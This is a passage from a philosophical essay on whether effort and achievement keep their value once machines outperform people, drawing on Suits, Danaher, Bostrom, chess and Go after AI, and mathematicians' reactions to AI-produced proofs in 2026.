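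The argument relies on people refusing to plug in, and since about 2010 several researchers have questioned why they refuse. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2025) points to an inverted scenario, in which people learn that their present life is the simulation and may unplug. If contact with reality were what they cared about, they should want to leave, but many don't. De Brigard takes this as a sign of status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. But unplugging could also mean losing everyone you have ever known, and reluctance to accept that loss isn't a bias.

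The philosopher Dan Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also concludes that status quo bias best explains the usual refusal, but his survey figures suggest a more mixed picture. Answers shifted by 16 percentage points when he trimmed irrelevant worries from the story, by 12 more when he asked people to choose for a stranger, and by another 12 when he removed the status quo from the stranger's choice. Only the last step, which accounts for 12 of the 40 points, isolates the status quo.

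People may also dislike the machine because it is a machine. For this reason, Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared it with less invasive offers, including a pill that produces the experiences. Some philosophers object to this whole line of research, arguing roughly that trained philosophers judge such cases better than survey respondents do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the expertise objection. Philosophers may judge better, but their judgment may also be influenced by years of hearing that the right answer is to refuse.

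These studies weaken the case against hedonism, but they don't show that hedonism is true, since people can be biased toward their present life and also care about reality. Even an unbiased refusal to enter the machine would give little support to premise 4, because the machine takes away friends, knowledge and achievement all at once. To isolate difficulty, we would have to compare two real lives, equally pleasant and equally full of friends and learning, and ask whether the one with hard projects is better. Intuitions about that choice are probably much weaker.

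De Brigard also mentions the virtual world Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, they meet real people there, and if they build something, they really have designed it. Their example suggests that achievement doesn't require physical objects, so people may be able to pursue it inside a computer game, but it doesn't show that feeling successful is enough.

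### How much of the evaluative claim survives

In the earlier example, a woman acquires a virtuoso's skill overnight through brain editing and then plays Bach every day. The theories disagree about what ten years of practicing scales would have given her.

For a hedonist, a musician who gained her skill without practicing scales missed only the pleasure that practice would have led to, minus the tedium. A hedonist can therefore claim that less striving is bad only by predicting that people who strive less will enjoy their lives less. On a desire theory, the musician has missed something only if she wanted to earn her skill. Bradford remarks that even then, the difficulty of satisfying a desire doesn't make its satisfaction more valuable.

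Suppose a woman wakes up able to play like a virtuoso without having practiced. Hurka can say that practicing scales would have given her thousands of linked goals that she never achieved. But her playing is still complex, so it has most of the value from the first morning. On Bradford's theory, music she plays without effort is no achievement for her, and she has to find something that is difficult even for a virtuoso. By Hirji's standard, she could achieve something great at once if the piece tests the limit of her new ability. But she would have missed the long development of that ability, which perfectionists usually value along with its exercise.

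Only Bradford's theory, then, treats effort as good in itself, and the cases of the poets and the tennis court weaken it most. Even Bradford says that difficulty is not the most valuable thing in life and that other reasons often outweigh it. Her later work also moves some of the value from exertion to success. In *Achievement*, a competent and strenuous attempt counted as an achievement even if it failed. In *Failure*, she adds that reaching an end is good in its own right and that some failures are bad in themselves.

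The perfectionist premise that all three share can also be challenged. In a later article in the journal *Ergo*, von Kriegstein argues that a prominent version of perfectionism can't produce a plausible list of what makes a life go well. Hirji presents her theory, and Bradford's, as accounts of what is valuable and leaves open how that value bears on well-being. A critic could accept everything they say about achievement and still doubt that the cheerful woman is worse off.

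If perfectionists are right about well-being, the most defensible claim is that people lose something when they stop developing their abilities and using them on demanding tasks. This claim is narrower than premise 4, and it gives no reason to miss drudgery or to mind when a skilled person finds her work easy. The loss is also only one among others. As Hurka (2019) wrote for general readers, games can enrich a life in a way that passive entertainment can't, but pleasure, understanding and love are good too. The cheerful woman may have had plenty of all three.

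## Can freely chosen obstacles replace necessary ones?

If machines take over the tasks that people have to do, people can still set themselves demanding tasks that nobody needs done, as runners and chess players already do. Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic philosophical dialogue, that almost everyone would do this in a perfect world. Suits sides with the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants work and has nothing to eat when winter comes. His Grasshopper holds that only play can justify work, and that if nobody needed to work, everybody would play.

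### What counts as a game

Suits's definition of a game has four parts, and a 200-metre race has all of them. The runners have a goal, crossing a line before certain other people do, that can be described without mentioning racing. They pursue it by limited means, running around the track. Rules forbid quicker means, such as cutting across the infield. Finally, the runners accept these rules because they want to race, and without the rules there would be no race.

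The last part distinguishes games from hardship. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses a slow method, but he isn't playing a game, because he wishes he didn't have to work that way. If he got the machine and kept harvesting by hand because he liked it, he would be playing one. Automation could therefore turn a job into a game even if the worker's movements stayed the same.

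Learning the violin usually isn't a game in this sense. Practice is the only way to learn to play, so someone who wants that ability has no quicker method to turn down. She would be playing a game if she lived in Bostrom's solved world and refused the brain editing, or if she only wanted music in the room and declined to use a speaker. As long as skills take practice, people who want them will face real obstacles and won't need to invent any.

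### Suits's utopia

Suits imagines something close to a solved world, where people can order a house by telepathy and have no economic or emotional troubles. He then rules out one occupation after another. Good deeds require somebody in need of help. Art, he thinks, requires conflicts and longings that utopians no longer have. Inquiry requires something unknown, and utopians know everything. Games remain, because they give people obstacles to overcome for the sake of overcoming them. One utopian, John Striver, gets bored and takes up carpentry, although he could simply order a house. Another, William Seeker, works out for himself the answers to problems others have already solved. Suits concludes that every trade that survived in utopia would be a sport.

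Suits rules out the alternatives to games too quickly. In his utopia, composers could still write music because it sounds beautiful, and friends would still enjoy each other's company. He allows that utopians might do other things, but he considers games the essence of their life. Hurka, in Hurka and Tasioulas, accepts Suits's definition of games but rejects this ranking because he thinks many other goods are comparable.

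Suits also imagined his utopia failing. In the Grasshopper's vision, some utopians decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and they outlaw the machines. Eventually everybody believes that carpentry and science are "vitally necessary tasks". The Grasshopper concludes that most people can't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. He also has a recurring dream in which everyone alive is already playing games without knowing it, and anyone he convinces of this ceases to exist.

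A Research Outreach article on the work of the Suits scholar Deborah Vossen describes this as a choice between mass delusion and existential oblivion, which Suits never resolved. Vossen tentatively proposes that the goal of life is the absorbed state of being "in the zone", so utopians would have the challenge of devising games magnificent enough to produce it. This helps only people who can become absorbed while knowing that nothing depends on what they do, and Suits's discontented utopians apparently couldn't. Mitchell, in *Game Studies*, considers the book's ambiguities about games and society productive, so readers may be wrong to expect a settled answer from it.

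### Trying to win for the sake of trying

The discontented utopians assume that if a goal is pointless, so is the effort of reaching it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2019) offers a way to reject that assumption in *Games and the Art of Agency*, which distinguishes two reasons for playing games. In "achievement play", people want to win, either for its own sake or for money or honour. In "striving play", they want the struggle, and they temporarily adopt the goal of winning in order to experience it. A player can do both at once, for example in poker.

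Nguyen used to play racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. Suppose a professional had offered free lessons to him alone. If he had wanted to win as often as possible, he should have accepted. He thinks he could sensibly have refused, because the lessons would have spoiled their evenly matched games. But he had to try hard to win each game, or it wouldn't have been a good game to enjoy.

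He also describes a party game in which everyone wears a paper bag on their head and tries to pull off the others' bags. The best part is watching the winner stumble around alone, not realising the game is over. This is funny only if the players were really trying to win, yet hardly anyone would play for the honour of winning.

People might want to struggle because it keeps them fit or because they like difficulty, but Nguyen is most interested in the beauty of the struggle. Climbers can feel that a movement is an elegant solution to a problem on the rock, and chess players can feel that their minds are only just equal to the position. Work seldom feels this way because most tasks are too hard or too dull, but a game designer can match the obstacle to the player. On this account, even an easy game can be worth playing, and the goal doesn't need to matter to anyone once the game is over. A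 hedonist could agree with much of this account, since the value lies largely in how the striving feels.

### Danaher's utopia of games

John Danaher thinks play of this kind could fill much of a good life. In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* he hoped that people would use technology to enhance their own abilities, so they could keep making discoveries and relieving suffering. He later came to think this plan was too uncertain, and worried that success would draw people back into work. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher 2019) recommends that people leave useful goals largely to machines and withdraw into games, family and friendship. His book *Automation and Utopia*, from the same year, also defends a utopia of games.

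Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that religion and consumerism are already games in which people collect points. Danaher objects that they don't meet this condition, because believers and shoppers take what they are doing to be real and important. But if people take their pursuits so seriously, many may be unhappy when they have only trivial ones left, as Suits feared.

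Danaher's main argument is about craft. He regards being absorbed in doing something well, as a chess master or a furniture maker is, as a form of flourishing. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he holds that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so that a person is courageous as a soldier or a footballer, for example, rather than in general. Almost any activity can support this kind of flourishing, in his view, if people pursue it seriously, it isn't wicked, and it has some place in a cultural tradition. He thinks the need to earn money distorts craft by pushing makers toward mediocre mass production, and that in a world of games they could concentrate on the work itself.

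But commercial pressure can also help. A maker learns from a customer who sends back a wobbly chair, and a deadline gets the chair finished. People who make chairs as a game would have to find their own strict critics.

Danaher also draws on Hannah Arendt, who ranked labour for survival below making lasting things, and both below free action among other people. He thinks games would leave more room for the activities she ranked higher, but he puts little weight on this argument. He relies more on the philosopher Brian O'Connor, who defends idleness on the grounds that someone who needs no employer or clients can more easily live by her own choices. This defence is hard to reconcile with the praise of craft. If an idle life can be good, people don't need games to replace the effort they have lost, so O'Connor's defence is really a reason to reject premise 4.

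### When nothing depends on the result

Many people will feel that a life of games is trivial because nothing depends on who wins. Danaher replies that only the outcome is trivial, since players gain real skills, make real friends and feel real frustration. That seems right, and if MacIntyre is correct, skills and virtues have always been based in particular activities. But games don't restore the value of actually curing someone, which Hurka found missing from a world of push-button cures.

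Danaher answers that every way of life gives up some goods for others, and that a life with more play and less usefulness isn't clearly worse. He adds that we may have a duty to withdraw from important activities that machines do better, just as people shouldn't insist on driving if self-driving cars are safer. At most, this shows that people ought to accept the loss. A surgeon may still be worse off after stepping aside for a better machine, even if that is the right thing to do for her patients.

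Critics may also call withdrawing from work selfish. Danaher begins his chapter with the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young people in Japan who have shut themselves away at home. He doesn't recommend their way of life, but he argues that jobs already take people away from their families, and he thinks withdrawal looks selfish mainly because other people currently depend on the work. That reply is fair if automation makes human work unnecessary, but it fails when people's effort is still needed, such as when an heir plays golf while the local hospital is short of nurses.

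### Obstacles that people could remove

John Striver can have a house whenever he likes, so he may find it hard to care whether his joints fit. Ordinary obstacles are harder to get rid of, and perhaps that is why they hold our attention. But the obstacles in a game are also harder to remove than they look. A runner who cuts across the infield reaches the finish line sooner but doesn't win the race, so she can avoid running the full distance only if she stops wanting to win.

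Nguyen shows how quickly this kind of desire can come and go. Before a board game, nobody cares about the green cardboard tokens. During the game, the players care intensely about who has more of them, and afterwards they put them away in a plastic bag. He argues that this works only if players forget for a while why they are playing. A friend's ten-year-old son enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept giving his father cash to stop him from losing. The boy wanted the struggle to continue, but the endless supply of free cash left little struggle in the game.

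Pointless goals can therefore hold people's attention for an evening. But learning the violin takes years, and nobody stays absorbed that long. Some days the learner won't feel like practising, and she will have to remember why she took it up. If her reason was the struggle itself, that may not be enough to get her started.

Other people can make a freely chosen obstacle harder to abandon. A player can't make an opponent stop trying, and the members of a string quartet expect each other at rehearsal whatever their mood. Suits described games with no set end, such as keeping a ping-pong rally going, in which each player depends on the other to continue. Shared pursuits may therefore survive abundance better than solitary ones.

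Danaher points to amateur athletes and hobbyists who turn up week after week with no prospect of fame. They show that people will stick with a demanding pastime for a long time when nothing forces them to. They are weaker evidence about a life made up mostly of pastimes, because many of them also have jobs and other duties.

### Does play borrow its worth from serious life?

Perhaps those jobs and duties are part of what makes the pastimes worthwhile. Carpentry may interest John Striver because people once needed carpenters. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, suggests that games refine everyday choosing and planning into art, much as painting refines everyday looking. If everyday life no longer required much choosing or planning, games might seem less interesting. Danaher's condition that a craft should have a place in a cultural tradition raises a similar worry, since many crafts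 became traditions because people needed their products.

An activity can continue after the need that gave rise to it has gone. People enjoy archery without ever having hunted for food, and sailing without any cargo to deliver.

Aristotle would have made a more basic objection. He held that when an activity aims at a result outside itself, the result is better than the activity. If so, playing golf can't be worth much, because getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing. Hurka thinks golf shows that Aristotle was wrong, but someone who agrees with Aristotle will deny that playing golf well has value of its own, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement.

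A more modest worry is that play needs contrast with work. Russell kept four hours of work in his ideal day partly for this reason. A Sunday climb may feel wonderful because the climber spent the week at a desk, and it might feel different if she climbed every day and had no job. Professional athletes train every day and many still love their sport, but they are paid, and their results matter to a crowd.

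### Lives already built around something else

Even if games could support a good life, people might not be able to switch to such a life. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) criticises the common reassurance that people who lose their jobs can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in something better. He accepts that other sources of meaning exist, and that work matters as much as it does partly because of how society is now organised, but he argues that a particular person may not be able to draw on those other sources.

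Part of the difficulty is social. While most people still have jobs and respect others for having them, someone without one may come to see herself as a freeloader, whatever she does with her days. The rest comes from her own history. Scripter draws on theories that people's lives get meaning from projects and identities they have built up over many years. A designer who loses her job to a machine can't just decide that music or tennis will now mean as much to her. She may lack both the training and the interest, and the devotion that made design meaningful may make it harder for her to care about anything else. He calls this the "accessibility problem".

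The speed and scale of automation could make the loss of meaning worse. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". If self-driving lorries replaced long-haul drivers within a few years, drivers who loved life on the road would suffer both. A basic income would pay their bills, but they would still have lost the life they identified with.

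This is a serious problem for Danaher, who thinks the move to a life of games would take only "a cultural reprioritisation". But Scripter limits his argument to the transition, when some people have lost their jobs but many others still work. Children who grow up without expecting to need a job may have nothing to mourn.

His argument is also about paid work, which may not involve difficult goals. A lorry driver might miss the road and the company of other drivers more than any challenge. People who have already built their lives around climbing or a choir would keep what matters to them and have more time for it.

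Scripter's account even partly supports the idea that chosen pursuits can replace necessary ones. If years of commitment make a job meaningful, they can do the same for a pastime, and he accepts that people can form new projects. A man who loses his career as a designer at fifty and takes up the cello may find by sixty that the cello is as much a part of who he is as design once was. But the years in between could be miserable, and Scripter warns that some people would never complete the change.

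### Helping and appreciating

People might also find meaning without turning to games. Knell and Rüther (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree with Danaher that full automation would deprive people of many achievements, but doubt that game-like virtual worlds are an adequate substitute. They call their alternative humanistic because it keeps people directed toward familiar ideals, "the good, the true and the beautiful", without altering the human form of life. People would do various kinds of social work, perhaps in small part-time jobs. They would also find meaning in appreciating things such as scientific truths or works of art, without having to produce them.

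Social work avoids the problem of pointlessness because somebody needs it. If a lonely old man wants a person to talk to, his visitor doesn't have to pretend that her effort matters. But this works only if machines can't do the job as well. Knell and Rüther assume that AI systems can't be conscious and so can't have genuine empathy, an assumption they admit needs more defence. They might do better to rely on what the old man wants. A machine can't supply human company, however kind it seems, so he needs the visitor if he wants human company in particular, but not if he would be just as happy with a machine.

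Appreciation is harder to assess, because Knell and Rüther leave open whether it gives life as much meaning as active production does. If appreciating excellent films for ten years is as good for the woman who watches them as learning the violin, premise 4 is false and she needs no substitute for striving. If it is a lesser good, it can't fully make up for the achievements she has lost. Knell and Rüther could reply that appreciation is most valuable when attentive and well informed. But it can take years of study to follow a difficult string quartet or a mathematical proof, so people who wanted that kind of appreciation would still have to take up a difficult pursuit.

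## Is striving still worthwhile when machines do everything better?

A student who spends years learning to follow a proof gets what she wanted even if a machine found it, but a researcher who wants to find the proof herself may be too late. In September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he never expected to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", but only for somebody's enjoyment or edification.

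Aaronson can still do mathematics, but he has lost one of his reasons for doing it. The argument that redundancy makes effort pointless starts from this kind of loss. People do many difficult things for their results. A doctor, for example, trains for years so that her patients will recover. If a machine would cure them just as well without her, their recovery no longer gives her a reason to train. She may still enjoy medicine, but some of that enjoyment probably came from believing that her patients depended on her, so her other reasons could weaken too.

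One reply is that nearly everyone has always been worse than somebody else at whatever they do, and amateur violinists didn't give up because of Heifetz. But Heifetz couldn't play at every wedding, and the best surgeon in the country has no time for most patients, so the second-best surgeon still saves lives. Machines that anyone can copy can serve everyone, so they could make people's efforts unnecessary on a scale that more skilled humans never did.

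A better reply is that effort can be worthwhile without making much difference. If a chemist makes a discovery a month before a rival would have, few people would say that her achievement is worth only as much as having the discovery a month sooner. On Hurka's and Bradford's theories, the achievement consists in what she did and how she did it. This reply works while the discovery is still to be made, but once a machine has made it, the chemist can only repeat it.

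### Bostrom's five defences

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is probably the fullest attempt to answer the argument. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs a job, "relatively superficial". According to Hammerton, Bostrom's answer is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. Russell had much the same idea. Deep redundancy is harder to address because it reaches beyond jobs. Bostrom extends it even to parenting, since a machine might look after a child more patiently and skilfully than any parent.

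The Independent reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against futility. The first is pleasure. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that this needn't resemble a drug habit. Someone could walk through the woods at sunrise and feel the joy of a first child's birth together with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. The second is richness of experience. People with enhanced minds could appreciate art and science far more deeply than people can now, and although machines could make the art, they couldn't appreciate it on anyone's behalf.

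Neither of these defences gives striving any role. If they succeed, they show that a life can be good without striving, so they are arguments against premise 4. Anyone who accepts premise 4 needs the other three.

The third defence is activity done for its own sake, such as dancing. The fourth is "artificial purpose", a goal that people adopt to have something to pursue. Climbing Everest is the standard example, and Hammerton adds that AI could design challenges to suit each person's abilities. The fifth, "sociocultural entanglement", covers purposes that come from other people and from traditions. A woman who wants to give her friend something she made by hand has to make it herself. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for anyone else, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her.

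Alexander arranges Bostrom's proposals by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who insists on making a positive difference to the world is hard to satisfy. In one scheme, Person A pledges to be sad unless Person B climbs Everest, so that B's climb spares A real sadness. Alexander finds this gimmicky. The problem seems to be that A took on the risk of sadness only to give B something to do, and could drop the pledge at any time. Football fans who long for their country to win the World Cup give the players a better reason to try, because the fans' hopes aren't a favour to the players.

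Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training plan exactly how much she could lift after a year, championships would go to whichever of a few gifted people missed the fewest sessions. That would be bad for contests, but many people run marathons with no hope of winning and a fair idea of their finishing time. Similarly, a lifter who knows she will reach 100 kilograms in a year still has to train to get there.

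Bostrom briefly suggests having places without the machines, where a climber who fell into a crevasse really could die. Alexander likes this idea best, but he asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help. A rescue service would remove the danger she came for, but refusing to rescue her seems monstrous.

Philosophers who think meaning depends on results will still object. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton reports it, a meaningful life requires an orientation towards the good that produces value, and people whose efforts are entirely redundant produce none. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough, and offers his own theory of meaning, on which it can be. Hammerton replies that Bostrom has shown only that one plausible theory permits meaningful lives in utopia, without defending that theory against its rivals. He also objects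 that Bostrom says pleasure might make up for lost meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Both criticisms are fair. Without a way to weigh pleasure against meaning, a reader who feels the loss of meaning has no reason to think Bostrom's optimism is justified.

Other people might not feel the loss at all. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people much like himself and says little to those who care about honour or having countless descendants. According to the Bayesian Investor blog, Bostrom passes too quickly over Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. If people raised in those traditions can live contentedly without a purpose, the distress of redundancy may come partly from a modern Western upbringing.

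### Credit and the leading role

People can also lose achievements while keeping their jobs. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe "achievement gaps", in which a machine does something good and nobody clearly deserves the credit. These are the reverse of the "responsibility gaps" that writers on AI ethics already worried about, in which an autonomous machine does harm and nobody clearly deserves the blame. Danaher and Nyholm think achievement gaps make work less meaningful.

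In November 2026 three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own achievement was to check, simplify and clarify the argument, and they were honest about that.

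Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, discussed both challenge and whether humans would keep the leading role in his Fun Theory essays of 2008 and 2009. In "High Challenge" he notes that people who imagine a future without work often fill it with computer games, which take effort. A game won by pressing a button would be no fun. He concludes that we should want better challenges rather than none, and that what happens on the way to a goal can matter as much as reaching it.

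"Amputation of Destiny" discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort alongside vastly more intelligent machines called Minds. Yudkowsky thinks these people have lost something, even though the Minds treat them well, because the Minds have replaced them as the main characters. He would prefer a powerful AI that wasn't a person and worked more like an improved set of natural laws, leaving people to run their own lives.

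That might spare people the feeling of living in somebody else's story. It wouldn't help Aaronson, whose theorem-proving is redundant whether or not the machine is a person. He would be needed again only if the machines held back. But then a theorem would go unproved only because somebody had chosen not to ask for a proof, rather like Person A's pledge. Withholding cures would be much worse, because patients would suffer to preserve the researchers' sense of purpose.

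### Chess and Go

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Ordinary phones can now beat any human player. People still play chess, which suggests that they don't try only when they could be the best.

Chess has grown more popular even though computers now play it better than any human. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members, and in 2025 that it had passed 200 million. Professional play has also continued. The international federation's rating list had about 900 grandmasters in 2005 and more than 1,700 by the early 2020s, and the 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of 2.5 million dollars.

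These figures show that a game can grow for decades after machines have surpassed every human player. They don't show that machines made chess more popular. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many players at about the same time. Many of the members rarely play, and the number of grandmasters tends to rise because they keep their titles for life.

Chess could remain worth pursuing even when machines play it better, because its goal exists only inside the game. A player wants to checkmate her opponent herself, under the rules, and a computer's win doesn't achieve that for her. Asking a computer for moves is cheating, just as taking a helicopter is cheating on Everest. Spectators also care who is playing, and they follow a championship to see two people under pressure even when a program on their screens shows better moves.

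Machines have still changed what the effort is like. Professionals use them to prepare openings in such detail that a game may go twenty moves before either player has to think of anything new. Some leading players, including Magnus Carlsen, have promoted a version of chess that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, which makes most of that preparation useless. Bobby Fischer proposed it in 1996, a year before Deep Blue's win. This version partly answers Alexander's worry about sports that people understand too well, since it shows that people can change the rules when a game gets stale.

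Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in history, is the best-known example of a player who stopped competing after machines surpassed humans. He lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". AlphaGo may not have been his only reason, since he had also been in dispute with the Korean Go association. But he had wanted to be the best at Go, and being the best human player no longer seemed to him to achieve that.

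Most of his colleagues kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the alternatives. The quality of play rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were more likely to be good than earlier ones had been.

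Players had more to discover after the machines arrived, which counts against the idea that people can only copy superior machines. But the researchers measured the quality of moves, not how much players cared about the game. Professionals also had a financial reason to keep playing well, and players who lost heart, like Lee, dropped out of the later data.

### Mathematics in 2026

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that mathematics has now had its own "Move 37", the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee that professionals first took for a mistake and later admired. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that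 the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had released hundreds of other results in October.

Several mathematicians have described how this affected them. In Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, says, "They have annihilated my field of research." He had cried so hard after the October release that he woke his daughter. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London, describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof, watched ChatGPT solve it at the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. He also describes a postdoctoral researcher who was thinking of leaving research.

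Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, rejects the idea that people can be happy writing proofs for fun in the old inefficient way. Hampshire, who is just starting out, calls this a story mathematicians tell themselves to cope. Part of the complaint is about money, since nobody will pay for such proofs and mathematics would become an evening hobby. But Hampshire also describes a "profound spiritual crisis", which a salary alone probably wouldn't end.

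Buzzard says he wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. His view carries some weight because a month earlier he had announced that Anthropic had beaten him to his own project, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, has a mixed view. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that exciting new things are becoming possible "but some things are being lost".

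Aaronson's posts show that one person can react in both ways. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and some graduate students later built their whole research around it. After a start-up proved it with an internal version of Claude, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he was satisfied that the conjecture was true and awestruck by the new state of the world. He was also disappointed that people hadn't proved it first, and fatigued by an endless supply of answers that he might never have time to digest.

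By late November, awe had become the stronger reaction. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) compared the new results to Galileo first turning his telescope on the stars, and foresaw "a whole new continent of mathematical truth". He left readers to decide whether to despise the AI companies for "bulldozing our garden" or love them for revealing this new mathematics. He prayed that his children would be glad to live in whatever world came next.

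In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. OpenAI's October release contained one, and their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". That night she texted that the proof was horribly written and its central construction was "alien craziness". She also wrote that a more natural proof might still exist, and that mathematics could become heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas. Within hours of learning about the proof, she had found a new problem to think about.

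All of this testimony comes from people who chose to speak, mostly within weeks of a shock. They are also anxious about status and careers, and can't easily separate those fears from the loss of a reason to try. None of them counted how many mathematicians have stopped working on hard problems. Their statements show that redundancy can badly hurt people who love a difficult pursuit, but not how many will give it up or how long the hurt will last.

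### Is understanding a refuge?

Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, remarks that if mathematics is for proving theorems, the week of OpenAI's release was a bad one to be a human mathematician. Many of her colleagues say it is for something else, and quote the late Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that a proof must give people insight, and that mathematics is therefore not under threat. Their definition doesn't change the fact that we now know the Riemann hypothesis is true. But they are right that something is missing, because, as Buzzard told a reporter, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

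Mathematicians can get a new result without understanding more. Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, points to the search for elliptic curves of high rank, roughly equations with an unusually rich supply of solutions. The two people who found a record curve of rank 29 could explain the geometry behind it. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came as equations with no explanation, and Scholze said that mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

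Tao wants mathematicians to care less about being first and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. People have already started doing this. Soon after the start-up proved Aaronson's conjecture, four researchers wrote an exposition that he calls beautiful. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof.

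Understanding may not motivate people as strongly as discovery did, though. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, after he had left academia and founded a start-up. He hoped that a young mathematician would write it up properly, but later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so. The proof was still unwritten, but nobody else could be first. If the lack of credit deterred mathematicians from finishing a colleague's theorem, it may also deter them from working to understand thousands of theorems produced by machines.

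Machines may also learn to explain proofs clearly. Buzzard says only that the deepest AI proofs come with poor explanations "at this point in time". A machine that wrote clear explanations would make the people who now write them redundant as well. Readers would still have to understand each theorem for themselves, but they would have less to struggle with.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the mathematician Mark Braverman argues that his colleagues should decide what they want from mathematics instead of asking what will happen to it. He thinks people have always decided how important theorems are, so they may revise that judgment when proofs become easy to produce, just as the price of gold would fall if somebody discovered alchemy. Whether people pursue mathematics for insight, sport or joy, he locates its value in human engagement rather than the output.

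This is a sensible policy for journals and prize committees. It would help the doctoral student and Scripter's designer less, because a person can't simply decide what to care about in the way a community can decide what to reward.

Some mathematicians have chosen to work without AI. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics can promise to find their proofs without it, and Scholze says he will "die on that hill". Such a rule makes research look like one of Suits's games. But some members joined because they worry about what AI is doing to the planet or to humanity, and people who accept the rule for such reasons aren't playing a game in his sense.

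### Which goals can a machine take over?

A useful test is whether a person would get what she wanted if a machine did the task instead. She would if she wants malaria to be curable, but not if she wants to run a marathon or beat her brother at chess, because those goals include doing it herself. Goals like these are unaffected when machines can do the task better.

Being outdone by machines shouldn't hurt people with purely impersonal goals either. A researcher who cared only about curing malaria would be delighted to hear that a machine had done it. But Mill felt no such delight when he imagined all his reforms succeeding. People like Mill and Duminil-Copin seem to want both a result that the world lacks and a part in supplying it. Steven Strogatz told Thompson that he too had cried, and explained why by citing a letter in which Archimedes told a friend that later discoverers would add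 to his theorems. Strogatz felt that the letter was addressed to people like him. If a machine proves the remaining theorems, the world will have what Archimedes wanted, but Strogatz will have had no part in it.

This is why machines threaten striving in research more than in sport. A chess player who loses can play again, but once a machine has proved the Riemann hypothesis, nobody else can be the first to prove it. New questions will arise, but machines may well answer those first too. Machines similarly threaten the ambition to be the best at something if a person, like Lee, counts them as competitors, though most chess players evidently don't.

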